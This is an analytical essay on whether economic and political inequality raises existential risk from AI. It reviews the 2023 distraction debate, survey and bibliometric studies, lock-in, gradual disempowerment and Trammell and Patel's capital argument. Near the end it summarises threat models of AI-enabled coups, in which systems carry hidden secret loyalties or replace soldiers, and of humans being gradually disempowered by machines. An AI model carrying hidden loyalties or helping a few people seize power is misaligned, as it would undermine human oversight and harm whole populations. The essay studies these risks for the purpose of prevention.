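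Even this cautious conclusion gives a lot of weight to a doubt. Nobody can prove that freedom of religion always minimises existential risk either, yet few people would count that as a significant reason to stop requiring it. Porter and Gibbons have specific evidence against democracy, which makes their case stronger, but they accept that similar arguments might remove other requirements of justice. They also point out that the experiments could not compare governments by whether humanity dies out. A society could only test something related, such as how well its government plans ahead. If the experiment went badly, the people with extra power might refuse to end it, which is the danger Schmidt and Juijn see in elite capture.

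Still, the argument shows that different inequalities could have opposite effects on extinction risk. A country might become safer by making incomes more equal and political power less equal. Someone who values both kinds of equality could then have to choose between safety and political equality.

### How strong the link is

Nobody has measured how much inequality adds to the risk of extinction. Suppose that narrowing income gaps in rich countries reduced polarisation by a tenth, that a tenth of the risk of great-power war comes from polarisation, and that half of all extinction risk comes from such wars. Narrowing the gaps would then reduce extinction risk by 0.5% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5). If the risk this century were one in six, it would fall by about 0.08 percentage points, preventing an expected 6.7 million deaths among the 8 billion people now alive.

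These figures are invented, but they show that even a weak link could matter a great deal, and that much depends on its direction. If there were a 55% chance that equality reduced the risk by this much and a 45% chance that it increased it by the same amount, the expected benefit would fall to about 670,000 lives. The evidence somewhat favors the view that narrower income gaps would make rich countries safer rather than more dangerous, mainly through their effects on government and conflict, but it doesn't show that the effect is large. Someone who cared only about extinction might do better to spend the money directly on preventing pandemics or nuclear war.

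Schmidt and Juijn consider it an advantage that arguments like theirs can persuade people who don't think inequality is bad in itself. But such people object to inequality only because of its effects, so their objection could disappear if the facts changed. If a caste order ran the world's only asteroid defence, and abolishing the castes would leave the Earth unprotected for ten years, someone who opposed caste only as a risk factor would have a reason to keep it. A woman in the lowest caste might agree to wait ten years for everyone's safety, but she would still have a complaint against the people who decide what work she may do and whom she may marry.

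## 2023 to 2026: whether talk of extinction takes attention from present harm

People who worry about inequality and people who worry about extinction have a reason to work together if inequality makes extinction more likely, but in the spring of 2023 many of them argued with each other in public.

### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, but also feared that people might lose control of civilisation to machines.

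Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied within days. In 2021 they had published "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of large language models, and Gebru lost her job at Google over it. They complained that the letter ignored harm that was already happening. Companies, they said, were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic text and images were spreading old prejudices, and a few people were gaining power, which worsened social inequality. They wanted regulators to make companies open about their systems and answerable for the results.

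In May 2023 researchers and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Interviewers asked some of them how that danger compared with present ones. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answered that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google, thought machines replacing us as the most intelligent beings was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) quote both answers as evidence that people in AI safety do not regard racism as a catastrophe.

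Tegmark's answer proves less than it seems to. If everyone dies in 2040, nobody will suffer discrimination in 2041, but a man who loses a job in 2030 because of his race will still have been wronged. By the same reasoning, an employer could refuse to pay a worker with a fatal illness, since the wages will not matter to her once she is dead. A just society does need people in it, but that justifies spending money on survival only if the danger is large enough and the money reduces it.

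The critics put AI's present harms ahead of the risk of extinction. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the editorial, asks why we should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Gebru also distrusted the people warning about extinction, since some of them had invested heavily in AI companies.

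Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, agreed that AI threatens humanity, but thought it does so by speeding up existing trends, such as growing inequality of wealth and income. He may have meant that inequality could eventually kill everyone, which would be a causal claim like Schmidt and Juijn's. Kasirzadeh later argued in detail that smaller harms could accumulate into an existential catastrophe. Or he may have meant that a very unequal humanity is in a ruinous state even if it survives. In that case he used "humanity" to mean the way people live together, whereas Hinton used it to mean the species.

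Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) tried to explain why some people put extinction first. They grouped seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The older ones look forward to technology that improves human bodies and minds, machines that surpass us, or the settlement of space. In Silva and Oduro's summary of the argument, these movements took ideas about IQ from early eugenicists, and most of their followers hope for a superintelligent machine. Some followers try to build it first because they fear that a technology able to create a paradise could also destroy everyone.

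Even if this history is accurate, it does not show that the danger is unreal. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were eugenicists, and researchers now use correlation to detect racial bias in software. Many people who fear extinction belong to none of the seven movements. But the history does raise the question of whether people with this outlook overlook harm to particular groups, which researchers can investigate.

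### The argument in four steps

The distraction argument usually appears in a sentence or two of an interview or opinion piece. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes up some of them.
3. Present harms therefore get less than they otherwise would.
4. That is wrong.

These steps don't imply that the two concerns differ in kind. Cancer and heart disease compete for research money, but doctors have the same type of reason to treat both, since both kill people.

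Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct from the press the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and find most of it unsupported. In their version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes anything away from present harms. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

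They doubt that attention is always limited in the way step 1 requires. Someone who reads about extinction may become interested in AI generally and go on to read about biased software. A rule written for present systems may also make future ones safer. But they admit that some trade-offs are real. A team with only one month has to choose what to work on. A developer who is mainly worried about present harm might spend the month removing racist text from the training data, while one who fears loss of control might think this would do nothing to prevent it.

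Step 2 is a claim about causes. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while warnings of extinction were becoming common. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both. They also point out that tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their products too, usually by playing down the risks. The comparison is limited, because a tobacco company gains nothing by telling customers that its product is deadly, while an AI company might impress investors by saying its product could become powerful enough to end civilisation.

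Some evidence counts against the idea that companies steer people's attention towards distant dangers. When Google's image generator produced inaccurate and biased pictures in early 2024, the chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. Later that year, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. If they were right, the company was trying to limit discussion of danger. But two episodes are too few to show how companies usually behave, and a company could draw public attention to distant dangers while also restricting what its employees tell regulators.

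Some people think extinction makes a better story than present harm does. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, one academic said superintelligence is easy to talk about because writers like Tegmark and Bostrom have such vivid thought experiments, which doesn't mean it is the greatest risk. If vivid stories are what distract people from present harm, ordinary readers should be among those distracted.

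### What people worry about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on whether talk of extinction takes attention from present harm, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five news headlines with short opening texts, all on one topic: existential risks from AI, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

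Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely the harms are within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The first experiment, in February 2024, measured only capability. The second, in May, measured likelihood and impact, and the third, in June, measured all three. The headlines about existential risk had these effects:

| What people rated | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
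|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | February | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of getting a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and anyone who tests that many will find some apparent effects by luck, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

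People who read about extinction became more worried about it, and mostly no less worried about anything else. In February they even became slightly more worried about immediate harm. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and matches the prediction of the distraction argument. It did not recur in June. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.29 points for the June result, so the true change in that experiment was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, and a fall as large as May's is unlikely. But half the participants in May were British and all of those in June were American, so the headlines may have affected British readers differently.

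Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whether or not they had seen headlines. Their answers also fell into two statistical groups, one for each type of risk, which suggests that people see the risks as different things. But the grouping doesn't show that people think the two matter for different types of moral reason, since answers about floods and burglaries might separate in the same way.

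Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor approximation of following the news for years. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones, and the experiments can't show much more than that. Ratings also don't capture the limits of attention, since a participant can give every danger ten out of ten, but a voter who writes one letter to her representative has to pick a subject. Hoes and Gilardi asked for some rankings in the earlier experiments, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings.

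Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, made people choose between messages about AI to find out which ones might get them to sign a petition or contact a politician. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans 15 questions each. Each question showed four random messages, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times.

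Messages about losing work did best, followed by those about what chatbots might do to children. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall and last or second-last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Inequality also did badly, although people aged 25 to 34 responded to it more strongly than to any other theme. So neither of the two concerns in this dispute moved people much.

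Three messages are a small number to represent a theme. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the overall score for mental health, and a badly worded message could have done the same to the score for inequality. An American worker who fears that AI will take her job while its owners get richer also worries about something close to inequality, even if she would not use the word.

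The results fit the ranking by Coleman and colleagues, in which Americans put reducing extinction risk well below poverty. That ranking covered extinction from any cause and did not include inequality. Someone who wants the government to relieve poverty may not object to great wealth at the top, so we can't infer from the ranking how people would compare extinction with inequality. The message tests compare the two, but only as reasons to act on AI.

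Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously, but they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead, because talking about extinction has not produced a public movement. Online searches for AI regulation stayed near zero after the extinction statement and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that people angered by such cases will demand independent audits and tests before release, which could later protect everyone from larger dangers. They admit that parents might instead stop campaigning once they get an age limit for chatbots.

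If their advice is sound, critics have little reason to fear that talk of extinction is capturing the public's attention. But a parent who joins such a campaign could fairly complain if the organisers drop her cause once they have the law they wanted.

### What researchers study

Talk of extinction may lead researchers, whose time is limited, to move from one subject to another even if it doesn't affect the public. Three recent studies look at what researchers publish. Two of them mainly show that AI ethics and AI safety are separate, not that one takes attention from the other.

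Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched more than 100,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for terms typical of AI safety or AI ethics. A language model then discarded papers that used a term but were about something else, leaving 6,442. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same field. Of all pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% can be connected in five steps from co-author to co-author. If the researchers had been assigned to the fields at random, the figure would be 21.5%.

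The gap is real, but some of the other results are less striking than they look. Roytburg and Miller emphasise that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. If fields were assigned at random, the figure would still be 52.9%, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from how co-authorship generally works. Of the authors with two or more papers, 51% had used terms from both fields, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two closed camps.

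For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, including preprints because safety researchers often publish outside conferences. They used a language model to score how far each paper discusses the other field's positions and how far it combines the concerns of both. They class 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged", meaning that these papers do little of either. Of the other 163, 72 place the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 try to connect them, and 32 attack the other field. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field, but only 1.5% of them do.

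Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scores cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. About a quarter of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers mention the other field, mostly in passing, and the rest may have had no reason to. Someone measuring whether face recognition works equally well on dark and light skin does not need to discuss superintelligence. Without knowing how often papers in other neighbouring fields discuss each other, it is hard to say whether 95.4% is unusually high.

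Silva and Oduro come closer to testing displacement because they follow both fields over time. They had language models classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety grew much faster than ethics and overtook it:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| All other papers | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) |

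Ethics papers' share of the total rose slightly, when it should have fallen if safety had grown at the expense of ethics. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled while the total nearly tripled. The share of all other work, mostly on making systems perform better, shrank. At the big machine learning and language conferences, however, ethics' share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, while safety's had reached 6.4%. Even there, we don't know whether ethics would have grown faster without the boom in safety, or whether the safety researchers would have spent those years making chatbots more capable.

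Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers are about understanding how models work internally, attacking models to find their weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 (1.3%) are mainly about the topics closest to catastrophe: keeping control of AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. Some researchers who study how models work internally surely do so because they fear extinction, and the count leaves out preprints and workshops, where more of this work may appear. But if safety papers did crowd out other work at these conferences, very few did so by discussing human extinction.

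Silva and Oduro are mainly interested in whose harm the papers mention. In their abstracts, 11% of safety papers and 78% of ethics papers mention harm to people or social groups. The definition explains part of this difference, because a paper that mentions only catastrophic risk, such as one on how to stop AI from killing everyone, does not count as mentioning harm to people. The figures show that safety researchers seldom write about the kinds of harm that ethics researchers study, not that they are indifferent to whether people get hurt.

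The findings on race are harder to dismiss. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in their abstracts, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro counted most research on social bias as ethics, which makes some of this true by definition. So they also checked how each of the 254 papers focused on race describes the harm. Only three use the language of safety. Several of the others study harm caused by safety measures. For example, filters that remove toxic language can work badly for speakers of African American English. A developer who installs such a filter to make a chatbot safe may make it worse for Black users, and a safety researcher who never reads the ethics papers may not learn of the problem.

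Silva and Oduro explain these results using the work of Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist who argued that Western thought treats one type of person, the prosperous white man, as if he were all of humanity. On this account, whether a harm counts as a catastrophe or as mere bias depends on who suffers it. This view applies better to lesser harms than to extinction, which would kill Black people along with everyone else. For example, a cyberattack on a bank can count as a safety problem even if nobody dies, while software that gives sick Black patients less care than equally sick white patients counts as an ethics problem even if some of the Black patients die.

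All three studies use language models to sort papers, and the categories are partly a matter of judgement. When Silva and Oduro had a second model repeat the work, the two sets of labels agreed well on which papers name Black communities but only moderately on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper. One of the two researchers checked 131 disagreements by hand and sided with the original label in 73% of them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, which makes the check less independent. Labelling errors could shift the percentages but are unlikely to account for a thirteenfold rise in safety's share.

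Following individual researchers could reveal displacement. If many people who published on discrimination before 2023 had switched to safety afterwards, and nobody had replaced them, critics would have the evidence they need. None of the three studies tracks individual researchers.

### Money and law

There is still little evidence that donors stop buying bed nets after reading Bostrom's calculation. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis by Grunewald, who found that organisations working on AI ethics were still receiving money in 2023 and that online interest in the subject had grown or held steady. That was within months of the letters, too early to see much change in grants that often run for years. Silva and Oduro write that AI safety has shifted politics partly through "monetary influence", but they measure papers rather than funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the effect of funding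 among their open questions.

Even complete funding records would not by themselves show whether AI safety had taken money from AI ethics. Suppose a foundation gave €10 million to AI ethics and €2 million to AI safety in 2022, and €10 million and €20 million in 2025. The share for ethics fell from 83% to 33%, but the amount stayed the same. If the extra €18 million came from the foundation's pandemic budget, the loss fell on people at risk from disease. If the foundation had planned to double its ethics grants and then changed its mind, ethics did lose money, although the accounts would look the same. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know what donors would otherwise have done, and so far nobody seems to have asked them systematically.

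There is more evidence on law, but some of it is out of date. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and other current misuse of AI but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. He objected that it covered only the largest models and ignored the risks of smaller, specialised ones. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In September 2025 Newsom signed a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, and the governor of New York signed a similar one a few months later.

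Silva and Oduro see the two state laws as signs that politicians now care more about catastrophe than about harm to the public. They may be right, but a law about catastrophic risk displaces one about discrimination only if lawmakers would otherwise have passed the discrimination law, or a stronger version of it. The most visible setback for work on present harms, the end of Biden's order, came from Trump's wish for fewer restrictions on AI companies, not from concern about catastrophe. The order had also required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. Trippenbach and colleagues expect American policy to favour the industry unless the public objects, and such a policy would be bad for both concerns.

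*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords did not rule out a catastrophe but called fears for human existence exaggerated, and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The article adds that lists of immediate harms drawn up in rich countries can also overlook people. For example, online misinformation campaigns had already caused trouble in Kenya before large language models, and might do more damage there than in Europe.

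Most leading AI developers have published frameworks that list which dangerous abilities in a model would make them add safeguards or stop. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Few set a level of racial discrimination at which the company must act. One exception is the framework from NVIDIA, which makes chips for AI. It requires an ethics committee to review cases of large-scale unlawful discrimination. The AI company Cohere also covers discriminatory outcomes in its framework.

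With such a gap, a model that helps someone make a nerve agent may not reach the public until its developer has added safeguards, while one that rates Black job applicants lower may meet no comparable barrier. This perhaps comes closest to what critics fear, because engineers tend to build the tests that company rules require. But a company can deal with bias under other policies, and leaving it out of a framework does not necessarily mean that fear of catastrophe displaced it. Without that fear, the companies might have had frameworks that covered discrimination, or no frameworks at all.

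*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions. It says that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against the idea that talk of extinction simply distracts individual people, but leave open how it affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. On the evidence so far, the third step of the distraction argument looks mostly false for public concern and unproven for research, funding and law.

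### When losing attention is a wrong

Suppose the third step were true, and a regulator moved ten inspectors from welfare software to advanced models. Whether that was wrong would depend on how dangerous the models are and how much good the inspectors could do there. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi mention, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction from human-level AI at 5%. Someone who accepts that figure and thinks inspections help can regard the move as a hard but reasonable choice, while someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion will regard it as a waste. People who call extinction a distraction are therefore assuming that the danger is small or that nothing useful can be done about it, which is what the two sides disagree about.

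Many critics also make a complaint that does not depend on how likely extinction is. Calo suggested that companies may like talking about a far-fetched danger because it requires little change to how they make money, whereas dealing with AI's effects on workers, privacy and the environment is expensive. The families who lost their benefits because of faulty software might ask the company that sold it for compensation. If its director replied that the world should worry about superintelligence instead, he would be evading a debt. His company would owe them the money even if he were right, because it caused the harm.

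A charity that has harmed nobody, by contrast, can choose between helping these families and trying to prevent extinction. If it chooses the latter, the families may be disappointed, but the charity has not broken any obligation to them. Talk about the end of humanity can therefore be an excuse when it comes from the director and an honest judgement about priorities when it comes from the charity. The families get less attention in both cases, so we cannot distinguish the two by measuring attention.

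## 2024 to 2026: inequality that could become permanent

In the debates of 2023, most people saw inequality as a present danger and extinction as a future one. But some writers were already describing an inequality that nobody could ever end, so most of its harm would fall on people not yet born. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent and drastic losses that humanity survives, so such an inequality could qualify.

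### Glass that sets

William MacAskill compared humanity to molten glass in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). People can shape the glass while it is hot, but once it cools it keeps its shape, whether beautiful or deformed. He calls this hardening lock-in. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines the kind that most interests him as a state in which people can no longer change the values that determine the long-term future.

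*What is lock-in?* describes one of his examples, the Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China, when several philosophies competed for influence. Confucianism later became the official doctrine and kept that position, with interruptions, for about two thousand years. But the last imperial dynasty fell in 1912, so even this was not permanent.

Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls three of MacAskill's claims contentious: that society is relatively easy to shape now, that people can shape future values, and that history tends to go from flexibility to rigidity. The economist Robin Hanson objects in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill uses one name for different things. These include one family keeping power while its values change, which would make inequality permanent, and a society's values staying fixed while power passes from one family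 to another, which would not.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can, might make either kind possible. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that it would allow people to build long-lived institutions with almost any goals. Software can keep an exact copy of its instructions, whereas human officials die and their successors may want something else. A summary of the work, also titled *AGI and Lock-In*, estimates that such institutions could last for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. These claims are about feasibility, and someone would still have to want such an institution and be powerful enough to set it up.

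An unequal order could last only if its rulers could manage without workers and soldiers, who can refuse to obey. The rulers' wealth would also have to stay undivided from one generation to the next, and no foreign state or domestic rival could be strong enough to overthrow them.

### From social harm to collapse

A permanent loss could also come from disorder. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, an abrupt event kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects, as when a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips uses every resource on Earth to make them. On the accumulative route, smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

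She illustrates the second route with a scenario set in 2040:

1. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. A basic income falls short because companies resist the taxes needed to pay for it.
2. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what to believe. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and AI systems single out some groups for unfair scrutiny.
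3. Criminals have learned to break into the connected devices that fill homes and cities. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents.
4. Markets crash and people riot. Because they no longer trust one another or their governments, nobody can restore order, and AI systems start to fail in hospitals and communication networks.
5. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

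AI ethics researchers already study most of the harms in the first two steps. Kasirzadeh therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat social and existential risks as separate. She wants regulators in each sector to share information about how harms add up, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

Like Kemp, Kasirzadeh expects a modern collapse to be worse than earlier ones because the world is more interconnected, and she cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and of other gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is harder to believe when the harms would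 interrupt progress, since a country with no electricity and a collapsing stock market can't easily build more data centres.

Kasirzadeh's scenario shows that inequality could conceivably lead to catastrophe, but she doesn't estimate how likely this is. Inequality is only one of several causes in the scenario, and the cyberattack could also happen in an equal society. If she is right, inequality is a risk factor for catastrophe, but it would not survive the catastrophe in the same form, because a collapse would also destroy the fortunes of the richest 0.1%.

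### Governments and economies that need nobody

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a future in which economies and governments keep working, but less and less for people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures now serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to keep them running. They suspect that we underestimate the second reason because we have never seen a society that didn't need people.

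Workers have received around 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Firms therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep human employees will lose business to firms that don't. People will then have less to spend, and more of the economy will produce what machines and their owners need, such as data centres.

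Governments also need people. They need taxpayers, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and let them prosper. States funded by oil can depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Governments need soldiers and police officers too, and these can disobey. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev and failed partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. An army of machines might have followed the order. People can revolt as a last resort, but a government with good enough surveillance might stop a revolt before it begins.

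Harmful ideas have also had a natural limit, because a belief that leads its followers to starve or kill themselves usually dies out with them. If AI systems could produce and spread such a belief among themselves, it could survive the people it harmed.

Kulveit and colleagues do not expect these systems to correct one another. If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, for instance, people will be able to buy food, but the government will no longer depend on their taxes, so it will have less reason to listen to them. Companies with more money can also lobby for rules that let them replace more workers.

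In the milder version of this future, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but no longer decide much. In absolute disempowerment, they can't compete with machines for land and energy and struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction.

The gap that widens here is between humans and machines, which is not quite what people who worry about inequality usually have in mind. In the extreme version, the rich lose control too. Humanity could be permanently powerless and still perfectly equal, with everyone receiving the same comfortable allowance. Kulveit and colleagues also say their argument is about whether present institutions roughly satisfy what people want, not whether those institutions are just.

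It is also hard to say who would be to blame. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which AI systems become capable, companies adopt them widely, and people lose their jobs and can't afford to survive. It classifies this kind of risk as unintentional and involving many agents. Each manager may only have wanted to stay in business. A deontic egalitarian, who thinks injustice requires a wrongdoer, might call the result a misfortune rather than an injustice, though people who saw it coming and blocked every remedy would bear some blame.

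*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a few people deliberately take power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government later uses in its army. Or a small group could have sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's, and use it to plan a takeover or design weapons. The paper recommends requiring AI systems to obey the law rather than one leader, checking them for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to the best systems among several institutions.

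A coup that used robots instead of soldiers would need far fewer accomplices. Among 10,000 soldiers, some might refuse or warn the government, but a conspirator using 10,000 robots would have to win over only the few people who can change their instructions. Those people might refuse too, and the danger is greatest only if machines have already replaced most soldiers. Even then, seizing power would not make it permanent, because the new ruler would still have rivals and heirs.

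### Fortunes that never disperse

Fortunes have rarely lasted many generations, because heirs divide or spend them, and wars and taxes destroy them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that this may change once machines can do all human work. They start from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit unless governments redistribute heavily or shocks interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. For example, he found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones.

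Suppose two families each start with €1 million and spend none of it.

| Years | Growing at 3% a year | Growing at 5% a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | €2.4 million | €4.3 million | 1.8 |
| 100 | €19 million | €131 million | 6.8 |
| 200 | €369 million | €17.3 billion | 47 |

After a century the second family is about seven times as rich as the first, although nobody in either family has worked. But the gap is easy to reduce or keep from growing. One heir of the second family could erase about 120 years of its growth by spending nine-tenths of the fortune. A yearly tax of 2% on the larger fortune would lower its growth to 2.9% and keep the ratio between the two fortunes from rising.

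Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As the rich build up more machines, each extra machine earns less and workers become more valuable, so wages rise. Whether this effect is strong enough to stop capital's share of income from growing depends on how easily machines can replace people, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ stays constant, then

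capital income ÷ wages is proportional to (capital per worker)^(1 − 1/σ)

If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, and capital's share of income falls as capital accumulates. Suppose owners get 40% of income and workers 60%, and capital per worker doubles. With σ at 0.5, the owners' share falls to 25%. With σ at 2, it rises to about 49%. If capital per worker instead grew tenfold with σ at 2, the owners' share would rise to 68%, and if it grew a thousandfold, to 95%.

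Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They expect this to change when robots and computers can do what workers do, but they don't say when that will happen. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines that could do all human work was just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058, but AI has improved quickly since then.

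Once nearly all income comes from capital, the distribution of income will follow the distribution of wealth, which is much more unequal. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and estimate that it is well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest income Gini they know of in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. A family whose wealth is an ordinary house would own almost nothing that a robot factory needs. Small savers may also miss the best investments, because many AI companies are privately owned and sell shares only to large investors.

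Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to import modern equipment that makes their workers more productive. Children would depend much more on what their parents left them. One spendthrift heir could still ruin a family, and his descendants could no longer regain the fortune by working. But the rich can prevent this by putting their money in trusts that limit what heirs may spend, and AI could enforce the limits. The world would then gradually come to belong to families who were already rich when automation arrived and who saved most of their income afterwards.

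Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, steeply progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They think a future democracy that tried this would have some advantages, because it would no longer need to reward hard work and people have fewer qualms about taxing inherited wealth than wages. But owners could move their factories abroad, so most countries would have to take part.

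### What economists replied

The economist Brian Albrecht answered in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that he finds it plausible that capital's share will rise, but not that it will reach 100%. For that to happen, either machines would have to replace people perfectly in every task, or capital would have to grow faster than labour forever. The second requires new machines always to earn more than investors demand. AI hardware loses value quickly because better hardware replaces it. If it loses 30% a year and investors want another 3% for waiting, each new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If returns fall below that, for example because land or energy runs short, capital stops growing.

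This is a good objection to the claim that almost everything will belong to the rich, but inequality could become extreme well before that point. Suppose the poorest half of people earn 15% of all wages and, as in the World Inequality Lab's figures, own 2% of all wealth, with everyone earning the same return. If capital gets 40% of income, the poorest half receive 9.8% of the total. If capital gets 70%, a level Albrecht regards as possible, they receive 5.9%, and at 100% they would receive 2%.

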